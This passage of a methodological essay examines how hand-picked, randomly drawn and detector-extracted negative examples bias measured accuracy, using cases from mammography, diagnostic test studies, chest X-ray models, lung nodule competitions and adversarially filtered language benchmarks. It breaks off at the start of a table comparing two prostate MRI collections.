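A group at the University of Girona had people pick the difficult negatives. In *Evaluation of the False Positive Approaches*, part of a thesis on finding masses, Oliver (2008) tested classifiers on manually selected regions. The larger of two collections came from a public archive of mammograms, the Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM) (Oliver, 2008, *DDSM Database*). It had 256 masses and 1,536 regions of normal but suspicious tissue.

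Oliver varied the number of normal regions per mass from one to six. The tests used leave-one-out validation, which scores each region with a model trained on all the others. Lladó and colleagues (2009), in *A textural approach for mass false positive reduction in mammography*, reported similar experiments with an additional method.

| Method | 1 normal region per mass | 3 per mass | 6 per mass | Source |
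|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Oliver |
| 2DPCA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.81 | Oliver |
| PCA | 0.75 | 0.69 | – | Lladó and colleagues |
| 2DPCA | 0.91 | 0.86 | – | Lladó and colleagues |
| LBP with SVM | 0.94 | 0.91 | – | Lladó and colleagues |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a small number of basic images, or eigenimages, whose weighted sums reproduce the training regions as closely as possible. Two-dimensional PCA (2DPCA) does something similar but keeps the rows and columns of the image instead of flattening them into one long list. Local binary patterns (LBP) record which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is and count the resulting patterns, and a support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the region from the counts. (The two PCA figures for three normal regions per mass may not be a real disagreement. Oliver gives an overall value of 0.65, but the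 six results by mass size in the same thesis average 0.69, the later paper's figure.)

Every method's A<sub>z</sub> fell as the number of normal regions rose. The ratio alone shouldn't change the expected A<sub>z</sub> of a fixed classifier, although Oliver expected the fall and describes the 1/1 ratio as the more optimistic test. A fall from 0.92 to 0.81 is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error with 256 masses and 256 normal regions is only about 0.013. Either the added regions were harder to classify or the classifier changed.

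If the classifier had stayed fixed and each larger set had contained the smaller one, the averaging formula would give the difficulty of the added regions. For 2DPCA:

- AUC against the original 256 normal regions: 0.92
- AUC against the next 512: (3 × 0.86 − 0.92) / 2 = 0.83
- AUC against the last 768: (6 × 0.81 − 3 × 0.86) / 3 = 0.76

Each batch would have to be harder than the one before. This could happen if the researchers started with clear examples of normal tissue and added increasingly doubtful ones, but it would happen only by chance if they drew the smaller sets at random from the full 1,536.

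It seems unlikely that most of the drop came from later batches containing more regions from dense breasts, which are harder to read. Oliver (2008), in *False Positive Reduction Step with Breast Density Information*, repeated the experiment after grouping the regions by breast density. Grouping raised the scores, but for 2DPCA they still fell from 0.96 at one normal region per mass to 0.85 at six, the same drop of 0.11 as without grouping. If a shift towards dense breasts had caused most of the original drop, grouping should have reduced it. For PCA, the drop shrank only from 0.13 to 0.10.

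Alternatively, retraining may have made the classifiers worse at ranking. Leave-one-out validation draws its training regions from the same set it tests, so the ratio changed in training as well as in testing. Masses make up half the regions used to compute the eigenimages when there is one normal region per mass, but only a seventh when there are six. PCA keeps the eigenimages that account for the most variation, and as normal regions are added, these will increasingly describe differences among normal regions.

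Oliver's example fits this account. In one size group, the second eigenimage was related to the absence of a mass, and the sixth and seventh to its presence. Eigenimages ranked that low account for little of the variation, and they would probably rank even lower as more normal regions entered the training data. But LBP's score also fell, from 0.94 to 0.91, and LBP uses a fixed rule rather than learned eigenimages, so this can't be the whole explanation. Retraining the SVM on a more lopsided set might explain LBP's drop, or the added regions might have been harder after all.

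Leave-one-out validation can lower the measured AUC, but this can't explain why scores were lower with six normal regions per mass than with one. When the held-back region is a mass, the training data contain one mass fewer than when it is normal. A program that ignored the images and scored each region by the share of masses in its training data would therefore rank every mass below every normal region, giving an AUC of 0. That share differs by about 0.2 percentage points with one normal region per mass and 0.06 with six, so any distortion should be weaker at the higher ratio.

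The researchers could settle the matter by training a classifier on one set of regions and then testing it, unchanged, on separate regions with one, three and six randomly drawn normal regions per mass. Any consistent fall in A<sub>z</sub> would then have to come from how the regions were selected.

Oliver also measured kappa, the agreement between the classifier's decisions and the true labels, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell too, as expected when the number of normal regions per mass increases. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a kappa of 0.80 with one normal region per mass and 0.66 with six. For 2DPCA without density grouping, Oliver describes agreement as almost perfect with one or two normal regions per mass, substantial with three, and moderate with more. Some of that decline would have occurred even if sensitivity and FPR had stayed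 the same.

Oliver varied the ratio partly to allow comparisons with other studies, which had each used a single ratio. At three normal regions per mass, Oliver compares the 0.86 for 2DPCA with 0.90 and 0.83 from two earlier groups. Matching the ratio is reasonable when researchers retrain the classifier at each ratio, but it doesn't make the comparison fair, because three suspicious regions chosen at Girona may be much harder to classify than three normal regions chosen elsewhere.

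The masses may also differ in size. With three normal regions per mass, PCA scored 0.53 on masses under 0.10 cm² and 0.83 on those over 2.70 cm². The smallest group had only 28 masses, so the 0.53 is imprecise, but the difference is more than twice the fall in PCA's score when the number of normal regions per mass rose from one to six. Oliver says both methods did better on the other collection, from the MIAS database, partly because its masses were larger.

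### Normal tissue drawn at random

Randomly selected normal regions don't depend on what a radiologist or a detector marks as suspicious. *Consistent performance measurement of a system to detect masses in mammograms* (García‐Manso, García‐Orellana and colleagues, 2013) used 2,330 masses from the DDSM and 2,722 normal regions drawn at random from its normal mammograms. The system extracted features with independent component analysis, which describes an image as a sum of statistically independent parts, and passed them to an SVM or a neural network. The AUC on held-out regions was 0.937 with the SVM and 0.925 with the neural network.

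The score of 0.937 on random regions is between the two Michigan scores and close to the best Girona score. This doesn't show that random regions are as hard as suspicious ones, because the studies used different masses and different classifiers. Random regions are probably easier, since most places on a normal mammogram don't look like a mass, and a weaker classifier on easier regions could produce the same score.

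The random draw also introduced a difference unrelated to tissue, because the normal regions and the masses came largely from different scanners. The DDSM's mammograms came from four institutions and several makes of scanner. Its normal cases are in 12 volumes, and staff digitized six of these, including the largest, on a scanner made by DBA. As a result, 1,668 of the 2,722 normal regions (61%) came from that scanner, but only 105 of the masses (4.5%) did.

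A program could exploit this without looking at the breast, by labelling every region from the DBA scanner as normal and every other region as a mass. It would catch 95.5% of the masses and wrongly flag 38.7% of the normal regions, for an AUC of 0.78. That is higher than the AUC of PCA at Girona at any ratio without density grouping. The Michigan manual set did not have this problem, because every film supplied one mass and three normal regions.

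As a precaution, García‐Manso and colleagues used each scanner's calibration curve to convert the images to optical density, a measure of how dark the film is. This should remove differences in how the scanners record brightness, but not necessarily differences in noise or sharpness.

Their main experiment gives better evidence. They trained the system on regions from one scanner at a time and tested it on regions from the others, so it can't have learned to tell scanners apart.

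| Scanner used for training | SVM: AUC | SVM: correct | Neural network: AUC | Neural network: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howtek 960 | 0.901 | 75.3% | 0.872 | 71.2% |
| Howtek MultiRAD 850 | 0.900 | 82.7% | 0.873 | 80.6% |
| DBA M2100 | 0.873 | 58.7% | 0.782 | 57.8% |
| Lumisys 200 | 0.879 | 71.7% | 0.864 | 76.6% |
| All, mixed at random | 0.937 | 86.9% | 0.925 | 85.0% |

The SVM's AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, so most of its ability to separate the classes probably came from something other than the scanner. The remaining gap of 0.04 to 0.06 could reflect the loss of scanner information, but the single-scanner classifiers also had much less training data and were applied to unfamiliar images. The experiment therefore gives only a rough limit on the scanner's effect.

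The share of correct decisions fell much further than the AUC, most of all for the DBA scanner. Its training set had 1,668 normal regions and 105 masses, while masses made up about two-thirds of the test set. A classifier trained on so many normal regions tends to label regions normal, which lowers the share of correct decisions when most test regions are masses. The classifier still ranked the regions fairly well (an AUC of 0.873 with the SVM), so a different threshold could have recovered much of the loss. García-Manso and colleagues treat the DBA result as inconclusive.

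The way they cut out the regions could provide another clue. For a mass, they used the smallest square that enclosed the radiologist's outline. For normal tissue, they chose a random size between the smallest and largest of the mass squares. They then shrank every square to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes more fine detail from large squares than from small ones. If large squares were more common among the normal regions than among the masses, lost detail would be a sign of normal tissue. Choosing the normal squares' sizes from the actual distribution of mass sizes would have prevented this.

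### Changing the whole set of test cases

These studies all classify regions that a person or program has already cut out, but Nishikawa and colleagues (1994), in *Effect of case selection on the performance of computer-aided detection schemes*, examined a program that searched whole mammograms for masses. When they varied the cases in the test set, the program's sensitivity at one false positive per image ranged from 26% to 100%.

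This range is very wide, but it reflects differences in the masses as well as in the normal tissue around them, because changing the cases changes both. Obvious masses raise the sensitivity directly. Normal tissue affects it through the threshold. If the films contain many structures that resemble masses, the program needs a stricter threshold to stay at one false positive per image, so it misses more real masses. The range also shows how much deliberate selection can change the result. Two teams that each collected cases in good faith would probably differ by less.

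A comparison between two programs tested on different cases is very hard to interpret. Nishikawa and colleagues recommended that researchers who publish a program's performance also report how they selected their cases and include histograms of the relevant image features.

Chan and colleagues did much of this the following year. They stated their two conditions for including a mammogram and published histograms of the masses' size and visibility. The masses averaged 12.2 mm in length and 4.5 in visibility, on a scale from 1 (obvious) to 10 (subtle). For the normal regions, they gave the three tissue types and printed small pictures of all 504, so readers can see what the classifier had to reject. But the normal regions have no difficulty rating comparable to the masses' visibility rating. A radiologist could have rated how much each one looked like a mass. The same ratings on the extracted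 regions would have shown whether the detection program's errors looked easier to a person too.

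## Biases of choosing negatives by hand

The Michigan radiologist picked dense, mixed and fatty tissue on every film, so readers know the selection rule. Most people who choose negatives by hand rely more on their own sense of what makes a good example, which can make the measured accuracy too high or too low.

### Clear-cut examples and spectrum bias

People tend to choose examples whose class is obvious and leave out the ones they are unsure about. This usually makes a classifier look better, because the classifier is most likely to get ambiguous examples wrong. In the invented test from the first section, the classifier wrongly flagged 84 of 504 normal regions. Suppose 100 of those regions were ambiguous and accounted for 60 of the false alarms. A tester who dropped them would count 24 false alarms among 404 regions, and the FPR would fall from 16.7% to 5.9%.

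The tester may have a good reason to drop cases that experts disagree about, since nobody can mark an answer to them right or wrong. But the classifier will still be given such cases in use.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test's accuracy changes with the range of patients in the study. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test may look more accurate than it is unless the study includes a broad range of people with and without the disease. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both at first and later disappointed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect" because tests naturally vary in accuracy between groups of people.

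Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by blood sugar. A test measures the underlying quantity with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the cut-off. A study that takes its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community will include few such people. UCSF's course text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* similarly explains that researchers who recruit the two groups separately often end up with people whose disease status is unusually clear, because they don't start with people whose status is unknown.

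Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with suspicious symptoms are infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time by the first study's figures and 50% of the time by the second's.

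### The size of the effect in medical studies

*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 184 studies of 218 tests. Rutjes and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. Both groups measured bias with the relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR). The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The RDOR is this ratio for studies with a given flaw divided by the ratio for studies without the flaw.

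Lijmer and colleagues found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group. Suppose a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in ordinary patients, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If using separate controls tripled this to 48 and left sensitivity unchanged, specificity would rise to 92%, and the false positive rate would fall from 20% to 8%.

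Rutjes and colleagues found a higher RDOR of 4.9 for studies that combined severe cases with healthy controls, but with an interval of 0.6 to 37.3. Only five studies had this design, and the two meta-analyses that included them disagreed. The overestimate was severe for a test for gram-negative infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The 1999 result is therefore stronger evidence that the bias exists, while the later one mainly shows that its size varies.

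Rutjes and colleagues also found the opposite effect in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than by their symptoms. These studies had an RDOR of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9), possibly because patients with an obvious diagnosis never reached the test, which left the doubtful cases.

The RDOR can't isolate the effect of the negatives, because severe cases raise sensitivity at the same time as healthy controls raise specificity. It can also miss a bias that raises one of these measures and lowers the other, because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, the RDOR may then stay close to 1.

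In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested four vision-language models on chest X-rays, changing only the negatives. These models score an image by how well it matches a written description. Each model scored the same 200 X-rays of people with tuberculosis, first against 800 of healthy people and then against 800 of people who were sick but did not have tuberculosis.

| Model | AUC against healthy people | AUC against sick people | AUC against both |
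|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.800 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.742 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.795 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.564 |

Every model did worse when the negatives were sick people instead of healthy ones. OpenCLIP, the only model without medical training, dropped the least because it was barely better than guessing even with healthy negatives. CheXficient ranked third with healthy negatives but first with sick ones, so a team that collected only healthy controls would have chosen the wrong model for a chest clinic.

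For some tests, the choice of controls changes measured accuracy much less. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a molecular test, then excluded four that had included people not suspected of having the disease. The results did not materially change, and specificity in the remaining five studies was 99%. This makes sense because the test looks for the bacterium's DNA, which other spinal diseases don't contain. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reported an AUC of 0.90 for a blood marker in trials that included healthy controls and 0.85 in trials that did not, though it did not test whether the difference was significant. The choice of controls probably affects image classifiers more, because different diseases can look alike.

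Many studies still use clear-cut controls. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer*, a 2026 review, rated 8 of 17 accuracy studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients, almost entirely because they compared known cancer patients with healthy volunteers. One study used hospital staff as its controls. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, also from 2026, covers 264 studies and reports a median accuracy of 95.3%. Almost all of these studies separated people who already had a diagnosis from a comparison group, which is probably easier than diagnosing a patient with early or unclear symptoms. Other weaknesses could also have raised their scores. For example, only 20 of the studies tested the classifier on an independent group of patients.

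### Examples that look difficult to a person

Some testers deliberately choose hard cases instead. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested AI models on 50 complex radiology cases, chosen to find the models' limits rather than to represent routine work, and acknowledges the spectrum bias this introduces. Choosing hard cases usually lowers measured accuracy, but only to the extent that people and classifiers find the same cases hard.

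Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.90 against all negatives, and the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width. A person rates how much each negative looks like a positive and picks the top 10%. If the ratings are unrelated to the classifier's scores, the AUC against the chosen negatives is still 0.90. It falls to about 0.85 if the correlation between ratings and scores is 0.2, to 0.76 at 0.5, and to 0.63 at 0.8. If the correlation is −0.2, the AUC rises to 0.94, so the negatives picked as hard are easier for the classifier than random ones.

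The tissue Wei and colleagues picked by hand was harder for their classifier than the detection program's mistakes, although a person might have guessed otherwise. Akhtar and colleagues' results on the 3,000-image test set of VinDr-CXR, a chest X-ray collection, may be another example. Two models had higher AUCs for telling tuberculosis from pneumonia than from lung tumours, although pneumonia might be expected to cause more confusion because it is also a lung infection. CheXficient had an AUC of 0.466 against pneumonia and 0.372 against tumours, and BioMedCLIP had 0.334 and 0.306. MedSigLIP showed the expected order, with 0.331 and 0.380. The test set had only 73 tumour images, so these differences could be due to chance.

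All six figures are below 0.5, and five of them have 95% intervals entirely below 0.5. These models usually gave a higher tuberculosis score to a patient with one of the other diseases than to a patient with tuberculosis. CheXficient's results need particular caution because its training data included VinDr-CXR.

Testers can check whether the negatives they chose are hard by comparing the classifier's FPR on them with its FPR on a random sample of negatives from the same source. If the FPR is no higher on the chosen set, those negatives are not hard for that classifier, even if they look hard to a person.

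### Equal space for every category

A person who wants good coverage often lists the categories that matter and collects the same number of examples for each, but real traffic is rarely spread evenly across them. The overall score will be too low if hard categories are overrepresented in the test, and too high if easy ones are.

The tuberculosis test gave equal space to healthy and sick people, so MedSigLIP's overall AUC of 0.800 is simply the average of 0.953 and 0.647. In a screening programme where 95% of people without tuberculosis were healthy, the same two figures would give 0.94. In a chest clinic where 80% had some other illness, they would give 0.71. (Both calculations assume that the healthy and sick people resemble those in the test.)

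The even split also explains why MedSigLIP and CheXficient appear to be tied. MedSigLIP scores 0.088 higher when the negatives are healthy people and 0.078 lower when they are sick people, so the two would tie if 53% of the negatives were sick, which is close to the 50% the test used. MedSigLIP would be clearly better for the screening programme and CheXficient for the chest clinic.

The distortion is larger when the categories differ in size. The VinDr-CXR test set has 2,051 images with no finding, 210 of pneumonia without tuberculosis and 73 of lung tumours without tuberculosis. MedSigLIP's AUC against these three categories together is about 0.85 if each is weighted by its size, but 0.54 if all are weighted equally. Reporting the result for each category separately lets readers apply their own weights.

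### One author's habits

Someone who writes 500 harmless prompts for a test will probably reuse certain phrases, lengths and topics. If the harmful prompts come from somewhere else, a classifier trained on part of this collection can learn to recognise the author's habits instead of harmlessness. It will then do well on the rest of the collection and worse on other people's prompts. If the classifier never trained on that author's writing, it is harder to predict whether the handwritten prompts will raise or lower its measured accuracy, because the author's habits may or may not resemble features that the classifier associates with harm.

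The habits of people who take medical images can also give classifiers misleading cues. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* (2025) examined public collections of ear photographs by covering parts of the images. A classifier that relies on the eardrum should do worse as more of the eardrum is covered. This happened with a collection from Türkiye, but classifiers could also exploit cues such as how the photographer had framed the picture. The paper recommends that photographers show the whole eardrum regardless of the diagnosis. But masking doesn't always show which cue a classifier uses. In a collection from Chile, classifiers trained on masked images still scored well because many test images had near-identical copies in the training data.

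The choice of participants can also leave a cue. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* examined a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech recordings. The model had an AUC of 0.843 on the full data set, but age alone predicted the disease about as well. All of the Canadian participants had the disease, so the model could also have identified them as positive from anything that marked a recording as Canadian. After the researchers restricted the age range, controlled for where the recordings came from and matched people by age and sex, the AUC fell to between 0.726 and 0.798. The model had apparently learned something about the disease, but less than its first score suggested.

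Akhtar and colleagues report a larger fall in AUC. They trained a conventional image classifier on one collection of chest X-rays, and its AUC was 0.999 on held-back images from that collection but 0.629 on two other collections. The negatives in those two collections were all normal X-rays, so they should have been easier to classify than the negatives in the first, which came from both healthy and sick people. The classifier had probably learned features peculiar to the first collection, although differences in equipment and in the tuberculosis cases may have contributed. Some images closely resembled images in other collections. Removing these and retraining the classifier narrowed the gap but did not close it.

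Testing on another collection won't reveal a cue that both collections share. For example, two hospitals might both photograph healthy ears more loosely than infected ones. It is safer to prevent the cue by having the same people choose the positives and negatives from the same sources, as the Michigan radiologist did. When several people write examples, developers can train on some authors' work and test on the others'. This also gives a better idea of the sampling error, since 500 examples by one author provide little information about how much authors differ.

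### When selection by hand is useful

Choosing negatives by hand lets experts check every label, which matters most when the FPR is low. Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, and 1% of the negatives are mislabeled positives. The classifier will correctly flag most of these, but the test will count them as false positives. The measured FPR will then be about 1%, ten times too high. Experts can prevent this by checking the negatives, provided they don't also discard every difficult case.

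A person can also look for cases that are too rare to appear often in a random sample. The VinDr-CXR test set has only two images labelled with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common cause of breathing trouble, so Akhtar and colleagues couldn't measure how well the models distinguish it from tuberculosis. A researcher could collect 100 COPD images by searching for them, instead of drawing about 150,000 images at random to find as many.

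The same approach can test a suspected weakness. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) examined whether programs that detect dementia or mild cognitive impairment from speech wrongly flag healthy multilingual people. The multilingual test sets contained only healthy people, so they could be used to measure the FPR for each language group but not sensitivity or AUC. The researchers added some of each group's recordings to the training data and tested on the rest. Since all of these speakers were healthy, a classifier could have learned to treat their accent as a sign of health. The measured FPR may therefore be lower than it would be for a program trained without that accent.

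Hand-picked negatives are also useful early in development, because a classifier that can't tell obvious positives from obvious negatives isn't worth testing further. If it succeeds, it still needs testing on doubtful cases. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) accepts separately chosen controls at the early stage but recommends that participants in later studies resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the test.

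Whether a hand-picked set is biased therefore depends on the question. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using QUADAS-3, a tool for judging accuracy studies, should define the ideal trial for each question before they assess any study. For the question "Does this model confuse pneumonia with tuberculosis?", a set of verified pneumonia images is close to ideal. If a classifier raised no false alarms on 300 of them, chosen without regard to how clear they looked, its FPR on similar pneumonia cases would probably be below 1%. A developer could also run a new version on the same images to check whether it fixed a known fault. But the developer couldn't calculate the classifier's overall FPR at a clinic without also knowing how common pneumonia is there and how the classifier performs on everyone else.

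## Biases of extracting negatives automatically

Extracting negatives with a program removes people's bias toward clear or interesting examples and supplies thousands of negatives with little effort. Researchers run a detector over the images, compare its marks with the reference labels, and keep every mark that matches no labelled positive as a negative. The resulting set depends on the detector's threshold, the positives it missed, the rule for matching marks to labels, and whether the labels are complete.

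### The detector's threshold

The threshold controls how many extracted false positives enter the set and how closely their detector scores resemble those of positives. Suppose the detector's scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUC over all regions is 0.90. If the threshold lets through 90% of the positives, the detector's AUC on the regions it marks is 0.80. With a stricter threshold that lets through half of the positives, it is 0.71. Another classifier that also has an AUC of 0.90 over all regions, but whose scores are unrelated to the detector's within each class, would still get 0.90 on both sets. A strict threshold therefore makes the set harder mainly for classifiers that score regions similarly to the detector.

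### Positives the detector missed

If researchers leave the missed positives out of the test, the remaining positives may be easier to classify. The lung nodule competition included 64 non-solid nodules, which look like a faint haze on the scan. VisiaCTLung, a commercial program for finding solid nodules, scored 0.775 on solid nodules and 0.033 on non-solid ones, according to Setio and colleagues. Suppose a detector with this weakness had produced the candidate list, and the test had left out all 64. With the same negatives, the second-stage entry JackFPR would have scored 0.885 instead of 0.872, because non-solid nodules were its weakest group. CUMedVis did about equally well on every type and would have stayed at 0.908.

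The length of a candidate list is a poor indicator of what the list misses. SubsolidCAD marked 291 candidates per scan and covered 36% of the nodules, while ISICAD marked 336 and covered 86%.

Researchers can instead add the missed positives by hand. The positives and negatives then come from different procedures, and this difference can leave its own cues (discussed below).

### Marks that match no label

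Under the competition's one-radius rule, a mark 6 mm from the centre of a nodule 10 mm across would become a negative. The DIAG CONVNET entry classified squares 50 mm wide, so its square around that mark would contain the whole nodule but be labelled as having none. A stricter definition of a negative has a different drawback. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-architecture study of specificity refinement and false-positive mechanism analysis*, extracted false positives from prostate MRI scans. They kept regions of at least 10 connected voxels that scored above 0.5 and did not overlap a labelled cancer. This avoids labelling part of a known cancer as normal, but it also discards any region that lies mostly in normal tissue and overlaps a cancer only slightly.

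Matching rules don't help if the labels are incomplete. Researchers discarded obvious errors and marks close to labelled lesions from the competition's 222 top-scoring false positives, which left 127. At least one of four expert readers accepted 108 of these as nodules, at least three (the original majority rule) accepted 69, and all four accepted 41. Between 18% and 49% of the 222 "negatives" were therefore positives, depending on how many readers must agree.

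The 69 wrong labels among the roughly 750,000 negatives on the full list hardly affect the AUC. They matter at strict thresholds, because a good classifier gives real nodules high scores even when they are unlabelled. The 222 marks corresponded to 0.25 false positives per scan, but the true figure was 0.17 if the 69 count as nodules.

Wrong labels also affect training. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *False Positive Reduction by Actively Mining Negative Samples for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, trained a detector on 1,970 labelled chest X-rays and ran it on 3,000 unlabelled ones. They then added the images in which it had found nothing as extra negatives and retrained it. False positives fell from 0.49 to 0.13 per image, while sensitivity stayed at about 0.89. With 3,000 X-rays that clinicians had confirmed as normal, false positives fell further, to 0.08. When the team used all the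 unlabelled images as negatives, sensitivity dropped to 0.853, presumably because some contained nodules.

The test images stayed the same, so these were real changes in the detector. Images without marks would make a poor test set for the detector that selected them, since its FPR on them is zero by construction. Extracted false positives have the opposite problem, because the detector got every one wrong.

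### Dependence on the extractor

Suppose classifiers A and B each wrongly flag 10% of normal regions and share half of their errors. Classifier C wrongly flags 30%, and its errors are unrelated to A's. On a test set made of A's errors, the FPR is 100% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. C ranks first even though it wrongly flags the most normal regions overall, and B ranks below C only because it shares so many errors with A. The Michigan texture classifier may have benefited in the same way because it differed from the shape-based program that extracted its negatives.

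*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of dependence in language models. It used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples of every class. An "adversary" model first converts each example into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each fitted to a random part of the training data, then label the test examples from those numbers. AFLite removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few such examples remain. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with 18 different adversaries on four data sets, and tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

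Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models got 80% to 90% of the full set right. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, no model got more than 45% right, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because a few examples can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

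Almost every model fell in the ranking when the adversary that filtered the examples came from the same pretrained model, usually by several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool particular models. On the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models performed at chance and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. This evidence is weaker because they could test only two of the models that writers had tried to fool.

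Filtering also kept more of the examples that people disagreed about. Each MNLI label came from five annotators, who agreed less on the remaining examples when the adversary was stronger. As with the lung nodules, searching for a good model's errors also finds errors and ambiguities in the labels. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, which might make the test fairer to each model but would still favour disputed examples.

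Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and later tests have had mixed results. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the ranking of models stayed close to the original, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. The filter used a general-purpose text-embedding model. If none of the ranked models closely resembled it, none was an obvious candidate for an unfair penalty.

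*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused. This kind of filter should favour the families that did the filtering, because it keeps questions they handled well. Those families did score higher on average, but *JMedEthicBench* attributes the gap to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. Only one model version was both used as a filter and tested, so the data can't really separate the two explanations.

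The effect can also be deliberate. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025) reworded questions so that one model's score moved much more than the others', enough to alter rankings.

Shu and colleagues argue that, in prostate MRI, false positives depend little on the detector. They trained five network architectures and found in all 35 runs that false positives had more cancer-like contrast than benign tissue. They conclude that the resemblance is a property of the images. But a detector marks regions that look like cancer by its own measure, so some resemblance is guaranteed. All five networks also learned from the same collection of scans. A better test would be to give each network the false positives of the other four. If the networks wrongly flagged most of them, the choice of detector for extracting negatives would matter little.

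### Differences in how regions are cut out

In *Classification of mammographic masses*, Wagner, Wittenberg and Elter (2010) examined how the outline of a region affects a classifier that separates benign from malignant masses. They compared an expert's hand-drawn region with several regions derived from it: the core of the mass (outlined by a program with some human help), the tissue just outside the border, and a band covering both sides of the border. They also used a transform that unrolls such a band into a straight strip.

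The hand-drawn regions worked best for morphological features, which describe shape. The unrolled strips were promising for texture and frequency features but unsuitable for features based on image moments, which summarize how brightness is distributed. The band covering both sides of the border did better than the outer tissue alone. Wagner and colleagues treated benign and malignant masses in the same way, so the outline changed the measured accuracy without indicating the class.

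When people cut out the positives and a program cuts out the negatives, the outline can also reveal the class, as differences in centring or size might have in the mammography studies.

Shu and colleagues' measurements may contain a difference of this kind. They compared the average brightness of each region with that of a 5 mm ring around it. On T2-weighted images, a standard type of MRI, the contrast averaged −0.56 for labelled cancers, −0.80 for false positives and +0.03 for benign tissue. False positives therefore stood out more than the cancers they were supposed to resemble. The outlines of the false positives came from the detector, which kept only voxels above its threshold, while the outlines of the cancers came from the reference labels. If the detector's outlines follow the darkest voxels and the reference outlines include some paler tissue at the edge, the extra contrast could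 come from how the outlines were drawn. Measuring the cancers inside the detector's outlines would show how much of it does.

The lung competition's second-stage test largely avoided this problem, because the detectors chose the positions of the nodules and the false positives alike.

### One candidate list for every entrant

The competition's shared candidate list made its second-stage entries directly comparable and let Setio and colleagues average the scores that different entries gave the same candidate. The best combination reached an overall score of 0.952, compared with 0.908 for the best single entry.

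However, results on the shared list didn't show how well an entry would do with another detector's candidates. One team, ZNET, also entered the contest for complete systems, where it found its own candidates with a neural network and used the same second-stage method. It scored 0.811 there and 0.758 on the shared list. With 0.811 it would have come fourth among the five second-stage entries instead of last. The shared list's false positives were probably more numerous or harder for ZNET, although the team may also have trained the second stage differently for the two contests. Missing nodules can't explain the lower score, since the shared list contained 98.3% of all nodules.

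A better score on one list doesn't guarantee a better score on another. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) tested programs that predict which genes control which others, and some swapped ranks when the set of candidate gene pairs changed. They swapped because their ability to separate true links from false ones changed, so correcting for the new base rate would not have restored the order. Swaps were far less common than they would be if the order were random. The paper recommends testing on at least two candidate sets and reporting how often the ranking reverses. A competition like LUNA16 could do this with the separate lists from its five detectors.

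The competition also didn't test the entries on independent scans. All the labels were public, and entrants without their own training data worked in ten rounds, each time training on nine-tenths of the scans and testing on the rest. A team could still adjust its design to suit the whole collection. One team with excellent results withdrew after a bug was found in its program. The program had not properly reset the network between rounds, so the network could retain what it had learned from scans it would later be tested on.

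### Which patients supply the false positives

Extraction also determines how many negatives come from people who have the disease. In Shu and colleagues' main test group, part of a Dutch collection called PI-CAI, 70.5% of the false positives came from scans of patients without significant cancer. In a second collection, Prostate158, the share was 34.0%. Almost all of this difference comes from who was in the two groups rather than from how the detector behaved.

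| | PI-CAI | Prostate158 |
|---|---|---|
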